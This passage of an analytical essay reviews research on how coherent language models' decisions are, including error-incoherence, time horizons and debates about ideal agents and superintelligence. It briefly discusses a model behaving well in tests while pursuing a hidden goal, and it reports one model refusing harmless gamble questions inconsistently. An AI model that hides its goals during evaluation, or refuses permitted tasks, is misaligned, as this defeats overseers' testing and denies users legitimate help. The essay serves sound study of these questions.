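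Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, using 21 token games and scenarios. Compared with bare gambles of the same size, the surrounding details changed the older models' certainty equivalents in 65 of 131 usable results and the newer models' in 43 of 141.

When older models chose the option with the lower expected value, it was more often because they let the details of the scenario outweigh the numbers than because they miscalculated. Outside the GLM family, miscalculation explained at most 5% of any model's choices of the lower expected value. Of the answers that followed the expected value, 35% of those from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, never engaged with the scenario, compared with 93% of those from GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reveal what determined its choice. If it does, some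 newer models resemble expected-utility maximisers in these tests partly because they ignore things that a real maximiser would consider.

### Acting on stated beliefs

Expected utility also depends on probabilities, which the gambles above supply. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) made models estimate the probabilities themselves. They turned records from 20 public datasets into short descriptions, such as a student's age and exam results, and asked a model for the probability of an event, such as the student dropping out. Then they gave the model the same description in a fresh conversation, told it how bad each kind of mistake would be, and asked for both a probability and a decision.

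Suppose that supporting a student who would have stayed costs 100, and failing to support one who drops out costs 1,000. If the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to the student dropping out, the expected cost is 0.8 × 100 = 80 with support and 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 without it, so the model should choose support. The two expected costs are equal when the probability is 100/1,100, or about 0.09.

Yamin and colleagues tested six small models from the Gemma and Qwen families. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Their stated probabilities also shifted by roughly 0.16 to 0.24 when the question included costs, after allowing for random variation between answers. An ideal agent's credence would not shift, because the cost of supporting a student, for example, is not evidence about whether the student will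 drop out.

Yamin and colleagues treat a decision that contradicts the model's stated probability as a failure to apply the costs. Aronowitz's problem about imperfect agents suggests that the model may instead have applied the costs correctly to a different probability. If a model outputs a probability of 0.2 and then does nothing, for example, 0.2 may be only the number it tends to produce when asked.

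These measures test coherence rather than accuracy, so a model that gave every student a probability of 0.5 and acted accordingly would pass. They also do not test whether a model follows Bayes' rule, because the evidence never changes.

### Size, generation and training

Ajayi and colleagues made the clearest comparison of model sizes, testing three sizes of GPT-5.4. The table shows, for six models, how often the sequences never decreased.

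| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The middle size of GPT-5.4 did best both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model without a reasoning mode, scored 60.0%, slightly above the largest GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not depend mainly on size, though they add that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4 far more than moving to the largest size would have. But GLM-4.5 did worse with reasoning.

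Size mattered more in the other two studies. Mikaelson and colleagues tested 15 OpenAI models from five generations and found that the larger ones in each generation had steadier certainty equivalents. In Yamin and colleagues' tests, larger models did hardly any better when they answered directly. But when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, three of the four larger models contradicted their stated probabilities only 5% to 8% of the time, while the others did so at least 15% of the time. Size may therefore improve a model's ability to carry out a calculation more than it improves the consistency of its ranking of unrelated outcomes.

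A new generation usually changes a model's size, data and training together, so successive generations are not a series in the sense used so far, where a single stated parameter varies. A trend across generations can change direction when developers change their methods. The smallest OpenAI models moved away from risk neutrality between the GPT-4 generation (8.97 tokens) and GPT-5.4 (7.06), but all sizes of GPT-5.6 then came within half a token of 9.49. GLM-5.2 followed the expected value less often than its predecessor GLM-4.6, unlike the newer models in the other six families.

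Anthropic's newest model in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, often refused to answer. It refused every question about gambling with its own tokens. In the scenario about independent decisions, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. Mikaelson and colleagues describe these refusals as extreme risk aversion in their introduction, but they excluded the model from their analysis, and refusals that depend on the order of the options are not evidence of any attitude to risk.

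Training alone can change coherence. GLM-4.5 scored 79.5% on the ladders without reasoning, while the version trained only to predict text scored 10.1%. Part of this difference may come from the method. For the second version, Ajayi and colleagues used the probabilities the model gave to each answer instead of counting answers, and even a tiny fall in these probabilities counts as a failure. The closest curve that never changes direction fits both versions about equally well.

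Some training aims directly at coherence. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) lists several projects that train models to behave the same way when prompts differ only in an irrelevant cue. Yamin and colleagues trained their six models to keep the probability they gave before seeing the costs and to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Three of the models then contradicted their own probabilities in fewer than 2% of decisions when they reasoned step by step and the costs came in a familiar form.

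What the models had learned did not always carry over to new descriptions of the costs. Yamin and colleagues described the costs in eight ways, including insurance, betting and a choice between a sure and an uncertain payment. An expected-utility maximiser would recognise the same decision in any of these forms. When the training left out a whole type of description, models that answered directly still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of decisions of that type. Three of the models that reasoned step by step did worse on such descriptions than before training.

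The utilities in this training also come from the prompt. Swapping the two costs in the student example raises the threshold from about 0.09 to about 0.91, so a model that gives a probability of 0.2 should switch from intervening to doing nothing. Yamin and colleagues also trained models to make no decision when the prompt leaves out one of the costs. In Mazeika and colleagues' test, the prompts contain no utilities and the models must choose anyway. A model that applied Yamin and colleagues' rule everywhere would make no choices in that test, so its utility function couldn't be estimated.

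## Whether more capable models fail more consistently

Researchers can also test whether a model that fails a task fails in the same way each time. Many arguments about dangerous AI rely on the assumption that failures will be consistent, because they concern a superintelligent system that steadily pursues the wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubted this and proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", according to which more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

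### A survey about intelligence and coherence

Sohl-Dickstein tested his theory on 14 scientists he knew, without telling them what it was. Four of them listed 60 entities: people, other organisms, institutions and machine-learning models. Five ranked the entities by intelligence and six by coherence (one person did two of these jobs). Among living creatures, institutions and models alike, the entities ranked higher for intelligence were ranked lower for coherence.

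The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. This may partly be because the coherence question combined three criteria: how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour, how consistent its goals are, and how far it avoids undermining itself. A university that teaches, does research and runs a hospital, for example, has no single simple goal, but these activities need not undermine one another. Sohl-Dickstein also accepts that people may find intelligent animals less coherent because they understand fewer of the animals' actions.

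A less coherent agent can still be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that effectiveness is roughly an agent's total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If capability grows fourfold and the fraction halves, effectiveness doubles. In the LessWrong discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a commenter objects on similar grounds that an agent need not be more coherent than people to harm them.

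### Splitting error into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein later co-wrote *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which used measurements instead of these opinions. The paper had models attempt the same task many times and split their error into bias and variance. Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the right one, and variance is the average squared distance of its results from their own average.

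error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

An error-incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, while 1 means its answers vary but are right on average.

Suppose a bridge is 100 metres long. A small model estimates its length as 85 metres half the time and 95 metres the other half. Its average estimate is 90, so its squared bias is 100, its variance is 25 and its mean squared error is 125. A larger model estimates 94 or 102 metres equally often, so its squared bias is 4, its variance is 16 and its mean squared error is 20. The larger model is more accurate and its estimates vary less, but its error-incoherence, the share of its error due to variance, is 80%, compared with 20% for the small model.

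For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of this split based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Squared error gave similar patterns.

### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included MMLU, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs software and automatic tests check the result. They also asked safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, the worked examples in the prompt changed between attempts, so the variance includes sensitivity to irrelevant changes in the prompt.

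Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning, or with the number of actions it took on SWE-bench. This is the paper's most robust result, but models also reason longer about harder questions. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their error-incoherence was much higher.

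This comparison holds the question fixed, but the question may still explain the result. Suppose short arguments lead to either the right answer or one particular wrong answer, while long arguments can lead to any of three equally likely wrong answers. If both are right 60% of the time, error-incoherence by the squared measure is 60% for the short arguments and 73% for the long ones. The difference comes entirely from the number of wrong answers each can lead to.

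When Hägele and colleagues instead made models reason for longer by raising the reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may therefore reflect a model's uncertainty rather than cause its inconsistent errors.

### Larger models

The effect of model size on error-incoherence depended on how difficult the questions were. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors in every group. As size increased, their error-incoherence fell on the easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Error-incoherence on the hardest questions also tended to rise with size in Google's Gemma 3 family, but not in Meta's Llama 3.

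Hägele and colleagues also trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict each step an optimiser takes towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, and bias fell faster than variance as network size increased. The researchers conclude that networks learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

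The variance in this experiment has a different meaning because it comes from differences between starting points, not between repeated attempts. The networks always output their most probable next symbol, so two runs from the same starting point would be identical. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post, adds that the small networks had a large bias because they could not follow the optimiser's path, not because they were pursuing some other goal. The fall in bias may therefore show only that larger networks are more skilful.

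Averaging E independent answers from the same model divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. In the bridge example, averaging four of the larger model's answers cuts its variance from 16 to 4 and its error-incoherence from 80% to 50%. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that variance falls as 1/E for o4-mini on GPQA, averaging up to 32 answers at a time. An agent that acts in the world can rarely average its attempts, because it cannot undo an action and try again.

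### What error-incoherence approaches

If bias keeps falling faster than variance, error-incoherence tends to 1. Hägele and colleagues warn that this may not happen when developers train a model on the wrong goal. They divide bias into the model's average departure from its training goal and the gap between that goal and what the developers intended. As a model improves, the average departure and the variance may both vanish, leaving only the gap between the goals.

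Suppose that in a series of models the first kind of bias starts at 0.8 and falls to a quarter of its previous value with each new model, while variance starts at 0.16 and halves. The last two columns of the table add a permanent bias of 0.1 in the same direction, caused by a wrongly specified goal.

| Model | Error, right goal | Error-incoherence, right goal | Error, wrong goal | Error-incoherence, wrong goal |
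|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 20% | 0.97 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 67% | 0.17 | 47% |
| 3 | 0.0425 | 94% | 0.0625 | 64% |
| 4 | 0.0202 | 99% | 0.0327 | 61% |
| 5 | 0.0100 | 99.9% | 0.0206 | 48% |
| 6 | 0.0050 | over 99.9% | 0.0152 | 33% |

With the right goal, error-incoherence tends to 1 while the error tends to zero. In Norton's terms, 1 is a limit property that the limit agent lacks. Error-incoherence is undefined for a model that makes no errors, because it would be zero divided by zero. A series can therefore approach a perfect agent even though its remaining failures look more and more random.

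With the wrong goal, error-incoherence first rises, then falls towards zero. Someone who tested only the first three models would probably expect it to keep rising. Hägele and colleagues believe the goals in their tasks were specified well enough for this not to matter, so their results do not show what would happen with a badly specified goal. They conclude that research on badly specified goals becomes relatively more important.

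### What the measure leaves out

Error-incoherence differs from incoherence in the decision-theoretic sense. The agent that pays $3 for a series of swaps from A back to A has circular preferences, but it loses the same amount every time, so its error-incoherence is zero. An ideal player of matching pennies chooses at random and loses half the rounds. If each loss counts as an error, this player's error-incoherence is 50%, although its play is perfectly rational.

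The LessWrong critique similarly points out that a broken model giving the same answer to every question counts as perfectly consistent. One of the paper's authors replied there that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence".

Another question in the critique is why anyone should feel safer with a model whose tiny error is almost entirely variance. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be "a much better position to be in". Such a model's mistakes would be less likely to serve one steady goal. But this is reassuring only if the measured errors are typical of the ones we fear. A model that behaved well in tests in order to pursue another goal later would show little bias in them. Hägele and colleagues accept that their method needs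 well-defined right answers, which limits what it can show about hidden goals.

They also expect inconsistent failures on theoretical grounds, because almost none of the possible systems that change over time optimise a fixed goal. The critique answers that almost none of them produce grammatical English either, yet training produces models that do. Developers also train models to complete long tasks, so the rarity of optimisers among all possible systems is weak evidence about what training will produce.

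A single figure for variance also combines failures with different causes. An agent may forget an instruction it read much earlier, or fail to look up something it needs. Repeating the instruction just before the decision would help only with the first problem. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), language models sorted every mistake in failed runs into 88 categories. The first mistake was a reasoning or planning error in 46% of failed runs. In about 43%, no single mistake was decisive and the failure built up gradually.

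Individual failures can be hard to notice. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs in that study, the last step looked correct on its own. Sohl-Dickstein, by contrast, had expected incoherence to be obvious at every stage of development.

### Longer tasks and inconsistent failures

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (2025). METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May it estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, although it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current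 tasks.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong critique asks how agents could be getting less coherent while AI companies compete to raise these horizons. Time horizons and error-incoherence can rise together because a time horizon measures how often a model succeeds, while error-incoherence describes the errors that remain.

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability s, and each result counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The model's error is then 1 − s, its squared bias is (1 − s)² and its variance is s(1 − s). Its error-incoherence on the task is therefore s.

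| Success rate on one task | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Suppose also that a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake at any point in a task. It completes a 30-minute task 0.3% of the time with a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and 91% of the time with a horizon of 214 minutes. Its error-incoherence on this task rises from 0.3% to 91% only because it now usually succeeds.

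But a longer horizon does not guarantee inconsistent failures. A model could reach its 50% horizon by always completing half the tasks of that length and always failing the other half, in which case its error-incoherence would be zero. Researchers have to repeat the same tasks to tell whether a model's failures are consistent.

The pass-or-fail score can also hide randomness. If a task is ten times as long as the model's horizon, the model in this example succeeds only 0.1% of the time. Almost all its error counts as bias, even though it makes its fatal mistake at a different point in each run. This simple example therefore cannot explain why Hägele and colleagues found higher error-incoherence on longer SWE-bench tasks. On those tasks, a larger share of the failures must have been on automatic tests that the models sometimes passed.

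Pass-or-fail results vary most when the success rate is 50%, so a model is least predictable on tasks near its horizon. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives an approximate formula that puts the peak in variability at 100 steps if each step has a 1% chance of failure. The exact peak is at about 69 steps, where the model succeeds half the time.

Results in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) roughly fit this pattern. As simulated physical tasks got longer, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% to 41%, 26% and then 7%. The standard deviation between runs was 6 percentage points for the shortest and longest tasks, but 17 and 23 points for the two lengths in between. These figures are imprecise because there were only three runs at each length.

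The models in Hägele and colleagues' tests date from 2025 or earlier. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks five times. The researchers left out another 24 customer service tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. Such errors also affect measurements of error-incoherence, because a model that always gives the right answer to a question whose answer key is wrong appears to have a bias.

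Rabanser and colleagues found that all the models often succeeded on one attempt at a task and failed on another. Newer models did not reliably improve on both sets of tasks, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This supports the view that greater capability does not by itself make behaviour repeatable.

The work by Rabanser and colleagues does not replicate the results about error-incoherence, because it uses a different measure. It scores consistency on each task as (2s − 1)², where s is the model's success rate on that task. The score is 1 for a model that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. If a model's success rate on a task rises from 50% to 90%, its consistency score rises from 0 to 0.64, but its error-incoherence also rises, from 50% to 90%.

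## What ideal agents say about superintelligence

Researchers can test how consistent today's models are, but predictions about superintelligence must rely on theory, and much of that theory describes ideal agents. Some writers argue that a sufficiently capable agent will look ideal to us even though it is bounded. Others think the ideal is a poor guide to the systems engineers will build.

### Mistakes that a weaker observer cannot find

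Yudkowsky wrote many of the entries in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment. Its entry *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines efficiency as a relation between an agent and an observer. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot predict the direction of its errors. A superintelligence would not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you should not expect to know that its estimate is 10% too high. If you could work that out, so could the superintelligence, and it would correct the estimate. Share prices are the closest existing example. They are sometimes badly wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict a 10% change in the price of a large company over the next month.

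An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best one you can think of. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* uses chess as an example. A chess engine from 1985 might lose to a fairly strong amateur, who could notice that it moves its queen too often. She can't find such a habit in an engine from 2015, so if it makes a move that looks weak to her, she should conclude that she has missed something.

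The engine can still be wrong. Suppose moves A, B and C in some position have expected scores of 0.60, 0.58 and 0.40. The engine plays B, the amateur would play C, and a stronger engine plays A. The first engine is efficient relative to the amateur but not relative to the stronger engine, and its move scores 0.02 below the ideal. Strong engines often choose different moves in the same position, and an engine may change its choice given more time. Unless the moves are equally good, at least one of them is a mistake, even if no human can tell which.

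The amateur can list every legal move, including A, but she cannot tell that A is the best. So the definition is useful only if "the best strategy you can think of" refers to strategies she can recognise as better.

Efficiency gives a lower bound on what an agent will achieve, and Yudkowsky uses it this way in a 2021 discussion with Bensinger and Tallinn. If people can think of a plan that would score 100 by an AI's goals, and they have judged the plan correctly, an efficient AI will score at least 100, perhaps with a plan nobody thought of. So we can reject a prediction that the AI will choose a plan that scores 60. But we cannot tell which plan the AI will choose, and we cannot calculate the bound unless we know the AI's goals. We know a chess engine's goal, for example, because its programmers built it to win.

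Efficiency does not give an upper bound on an agent's capability. Arbital compares the agent to a time machine that checks the outcome of every possible output and picks the one that leads to the most paperclips. This metaphor discourages people from imagining they could talk the agent out of its plan. But a time machine could also immediately produce a 4,096-bit encryption key that a bounded superintelligence might never find, so Arbital warns against using the metaphor to judge how capable the agent would be.

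### Whether a powerful agent has to be efficient

A comment on Arbital's page about efficiency offers a short proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at every task. If people could predict an error in its estimates, the superintelligence could too, because it is better than people at predicting such errors. It would then correct the error, because it would not knowingly remain biased. This last claim is doubtful for a bounded agent. If the bias loses the agent 2 units a year and correcting for it would use up 5, the agent does better to stay biased, even though people can see the bias.

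Another comment on the same page objects that efficiency is enough to produce many interesting effects but necessary for almost none of them. Corporations, for example, can do things far beyond any individual, yet Arbital points out that they are not efficient. Its evidence is that a company's share price often rises when it fires its chief executive, because investors had known for years that he was a mistake. *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* adds that corporations pursue goals and seek power although nobody assumes that their goals are coherent.

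A system can also be far better than people without being the best possible. *An Advent of Thought* gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Nobody found the best settings for its training. If the best settings had halved the 40 million games it needed, they might have saved 12 hours.

### Looking coherent

Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* makes a similar argument about coherence, while accepting that perfect coherence takes too much computation. Suppose lemma B makes theorem A much easier to prove. When asked about A, an agent gives it a credence of 0.3. When then asked whether A and B are both true, it notices how the lemma helps and answers 0.5. The agent has received no outside evidence in between, but its answers are incoherent because A and B together cannot be more probable than A alone.

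The page argues that people will not be able to predict any large violation of this kind in an advanced agent. If a violation is simple enough for people to predict, the agent can find it too, and if it matters enough for people to notice, it does enough damage to be worth removing.

How well this argument works depends on the observer's tools. Ajayi and colleagues found incoherent preferences in language models by asking them thousands of questions and counting the answers. Someone who watched the same models make a few choices would probably have missed the incoherence. An observer with a second AI system of similar ability is no longer much weaker than the agent, and may find violations that no unaided person could.

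The agent must also have been under strong pressure to remove its mistakes. Yudkowsky and alexei (2015) argue in *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* that this is likely, because the practical ways of building a powerful agent involve such pressure and a powerful agent would probably apply it to itself. Yudkowsky put the probability at 75%. The main exception is a system that becomes powerful by running known algorithms on a huge amount of hardware without improving itself.

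Even if people can find no violations, it does not follow that they should reason about the agent as if it were ideal. Arbital lists this inference as a separate assumption and reports no known relevant case where it fails. Critch's FairBots may be one. Even a slight doubt about an opponent's code can make a FairBot defect, and an observer who overlooked that doubt would predict cooperation. Arbital recommends that safety methods not depend on advanced agents being coherent unless there are further safeguards.

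### Solving a problem with unlimited computing power

The ideal can also help people understand a problem, even if it does not predict how any real system will behave. *Unbounded analysis* describes asking what a program would do on an impossibly large computer. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine with a person hidden inside. He argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before, whereas each step of a calculation does. In 1950, Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every line of play. The search is finite because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. It took another 47 years and several new ideas for a computer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

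Shannon's program showed what kind of work a chess program has to do, which Poe had not understood. If people can't solve a problem with unlimited computing power, they can't solve it with limited computing power either. But nobody could predict from the way the unlimited program plays which mistakes Deep Blue would make, or when programmers would find the missing ideas.

The method can go wrong because nobody can run the program to check it. A designer might define a chess program as one that picks the move with the highest "ideal goodness" and notice only when writing the code that nothing specifies how to calculate this. A designer can also assume away the difficulty. For example, the question of how an agent could trust an improved version of itself becomes easy if the agent can simulate its successor exactly, but the agent must then be larger than its successor. *Unbounded analysis*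 recommends adding a requirement in such cases. Here, the agent would have to approve its successor without knowing exactly what it will do.

AIXI was important partly because it was the first complete description of an unbounded agent, so people could say precisely what was wrong with its goals. But it does not cover an agent that can drop an anvil on its own head, and nobody has a solution for such agents, even one that assumes unlimited computing power.

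### Momentum or fitness

Such analysis is more useful if there is a simple theory of intelligence to find. *Something like realism about rationality* recounts that in 2018 Ngo named the view that intelligence is more like momentum than evolutionary fitness "realism about rationality". The momentum of any everyday object is its mass times its velocity. Fitness is also a useful concept, but biologists can't write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of its basic traits, because it depends on the whole organism and its surroundings. Ngo suspected that intelligence was more like fitness. He thought realists were too quick to assume that there is one ideal decision theory, or that contradictory preferences are bad even when they do no harm.

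The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that biologists do have a mathematical theory of evolution, and that particular organisms are messy because each is one arbitrary result among many. Similarly, physics can explain what kinds of continents are possible, though nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. She thinks a theory of intelligence should be at least as simple as physics, since it would describe how to find the right physical theory. She also argues that theory matters most when failures are too rare to find by testing, as with a car that occasionally explodes.

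Ngo answered that a general theory of evolution does not help anyone build a better bird. Similarly, we might learn from a general theory of intelligence only that agents with more computing power do better in new environments, which is of little use for safety.

Matrix multiplication was another test case in this debate. The usual method multiplies two matrices using 8 multiplications of matrices half the size, and a more complicated method uses 7. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, applying the second method repeatedly reduces the number of basic multiplications from about 1.07 billion to 282 million. Even faster methods are more complicated still. One commenter concluded that algorithms do not get simpler as they get better. Kosoy replied that either a simple method comes close to the best possible speed or there is an endless series of ever more complicated methods, and that a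 theory could describe either case. In the second case, the speed would have a simple limit, but the series would not end in a simplest or best program.

Rohin Shah argues that even if a theory of rationality exists, it may be too imprecise to build on. Engineers can design a search engine on top of logic gates because the theory of gates is almost exact. *Something like realism about rationality* gives three premises for his argument: imprecise theories rarely support designs several levels above them, real AI systems are several levels above theories of rationality, and those theories will remain imprecise. Demski seems to reject the last premise. He expects that learning to build agents from the ground up would also help us predict other systems, at least roughly. Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models gives his view some support because it has an explicit error bound, but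 it covers only one property of an agent.

Ngo later wrote that the core disagreement was over how much we can learn about the systems we worry about from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence. He subsequently said that he had come to hold a view very close to the realism he had criticised, but his earlier arguments still need an answer.

### The first dangerous systems

In 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated how AI would get from existing systems to much more capable ones. Ngo saw a continuous spectrum from memorising patterns to general intelligence. He argued that to memorise more patterns, a system has to learn how they fit together, so it gradually builds a model of the world. Yudkowsky accepted the spectrum but doubted that systems like GPT-3 could get far enough along it by memorising more. Earlier designs could memorise shallow patterns but had trouble with deeper ones, and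 he thought these systems might run into the same difficulty.

They also disagreed about what human evolution implies for AI. Humans became much more capable than chimpanzees in a short time by evolutionary standards, and Ngo once thought this made a similar jump in AI likely. In another part of their conversation, he explained that he changed his mind after looking at the details. He thinks a rapid growth of culture caused part of the human jump, whereas AI systems learn from human culture from the start. Yudkowsky replied that AI will involve other factors that were absent in humans. Both arguments show why the human case is weak evidence by itself, since we need to know what caused the jump before we can expect it to happen again.

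In Daniel Filan's 2022 interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo compared reasoning from ideal agents to designing a train by asking what happens as it approaches the speed of light. At 300 kilometres per hour, relativity slows the train's clocks by about 4 parts in 100 trillion, so the designer should think about practical problems such as braking instead.

Filan objected that if he can think of a strategy that an ideal agent would use, a more capable system can too. Training would then favour that strategy if it helped the system perform its training task. Ngo replied that the important question is whether the system will want to do things that harm people. Training shapes a system's motives through a huge number of small adjustments, and he doubts that precise reasoning about the limit of intelligence can predict the result. Knowing that an agent is efficient doesn't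 answer this question either, because efficiency measures the agent's success by its own preferences.

Ngo also criticised researchers who pay too little attention to the pressure that training applies. Some hope to build "myopic" systems that care only about the near future. Ngo thinks that a highly competent system must have been under pressure to achieve things over long periods, and that calling it myopic does not remove this pressure.

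### Systems with many parts

Ngo has a related complaint about shard theory, which describes a trained network as many small decision rules, or "shards", that become active in different situations. Its supporters developed it partly as an alternative to the expected-utility maximiser. Ngo objects that they neglect the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from such rules. Another researcher added that the theory starts with simple rules such as "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that negotiate like rational agents, but explains little of what happens in between. In 2025 Ngo proposed looking for a "scale-free" theory of agency, which would describe a part of a mind, a whole person and an organisation in the same terms.

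Eric Drexler questions whether the parts need to form a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes a future in which many AI services each perform a limited task. Together they could do everything a superintelligent agent could, including developing new services, without sharing a goal.

A group of services can also have inconsistent preferences even when each service is consistent. Suppose three services rank factory designs A, B and C, and the company follows the majority.

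| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A | B | C |
| Safety | B | C | A |
| Speed | C | A | B |

Two services prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Every service has a consistent ranking, but the company's preferences are circular. The company could appoint a manager to settle such cases, but it might not need one if it rarely faces all three choices.

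Drexler's argument shows that superintelligent capabilities do not require a single agent, but developers might still build one. Ngo told Filan that training a whole system on one signal shapes all its parts to work together, which makes it more efficient than many separate systems. He also expects developers to run many copies of the system because copying takes few resources, so the result could be a large group of agents.

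*Contra “Strong Coherence”* goes further than Drexler and suggests that strongly coherent agents may be unnatural in a universe like ours. It argues that powerful real systems will be of a different type, so most work on ideal agents will not apply to them. This prediction is as bold as the claim that all powerful systems will become coherent.

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt takes a middle position in his 2022 essays *More Is Different for AI*. He treats thought experiments about ideal optimisers as one guide among several, alongside current AI systems and humans. Such a thought experiment can help researchers notice a possible failure that no current system has shown, and they can then use evidence from real systems to judge how likely it is.

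### Taking the extrapolation apart

People who use the ideal rational agent to predict superintelligence often measure a trend, assume it will continue, take its endpoint to be the ideal agent, and then expect systems that have not reached that endpoint to have the ideal agent's properties. Each step needs its own support.

Suppose four successive models make choices that contradict their stated goals in 8%, 4%, 2% and 1% of tests. To treat this as a trend in coherence, we need to know what changed between the models. If the developers trained the later models on similar tests, those models may be no more coherent than the earlier ones in other situations. The same problem applies to the language models discussed earlier, because each generation differs from the last in several ways and the results depend on the test.

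We have reason to expect the rate to keep halving only if something will continue to cause it. Developers may stop working on the problem when customers no longer notice it, and exploiters have less to gain from small inconsistencies than from large ones.

Even if the rate at which agents contradict their goals tends to zero, the endpoint may not be an expected-utility maximiser. Agents with preferential gaps and agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory might also never contradict their goals. As Norton's cases show, the series may also have no agent at its end, or one that lacks the property we were tracking.

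To apply the ideal agent's properties to a real system, we need to know how much those properties change when an agent falls slightly short of the ideal. Suppose an ideal agent carries out every plan without mistakes, while a real system has a small, independent chance of a fatal mistake at each step. The table shows the probability that the real system completes the plan.

| Chance of a fatal mistake per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
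|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 13% | about 2 in a billion |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

For a plan of any fixed length, the system approaches the ideal as its mistakes become rarer. But for any fixed chance of a mistake, a long enough plan will almost certainly fail. A system that can notice and correct its mistakes would do much better, so we would also need to know how often it does that.

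We can use relative efficiency to make predictions about a system without referring to an ideal endpoint. If people can complete a plan 60% of the time, a system that is efficient relative to them and has the same goal and options will do at least as well, however far it is from ideal. But we need evidence that the system is efficient at plans of that kind. If a chess engine wins 300 independent games against people without a loss or draw, we can be about 95% confident that it wins more than 99% of such games. We can't run 300 independent trials of a plan to manage a company for ten years before deciding whether to trust the system with it.
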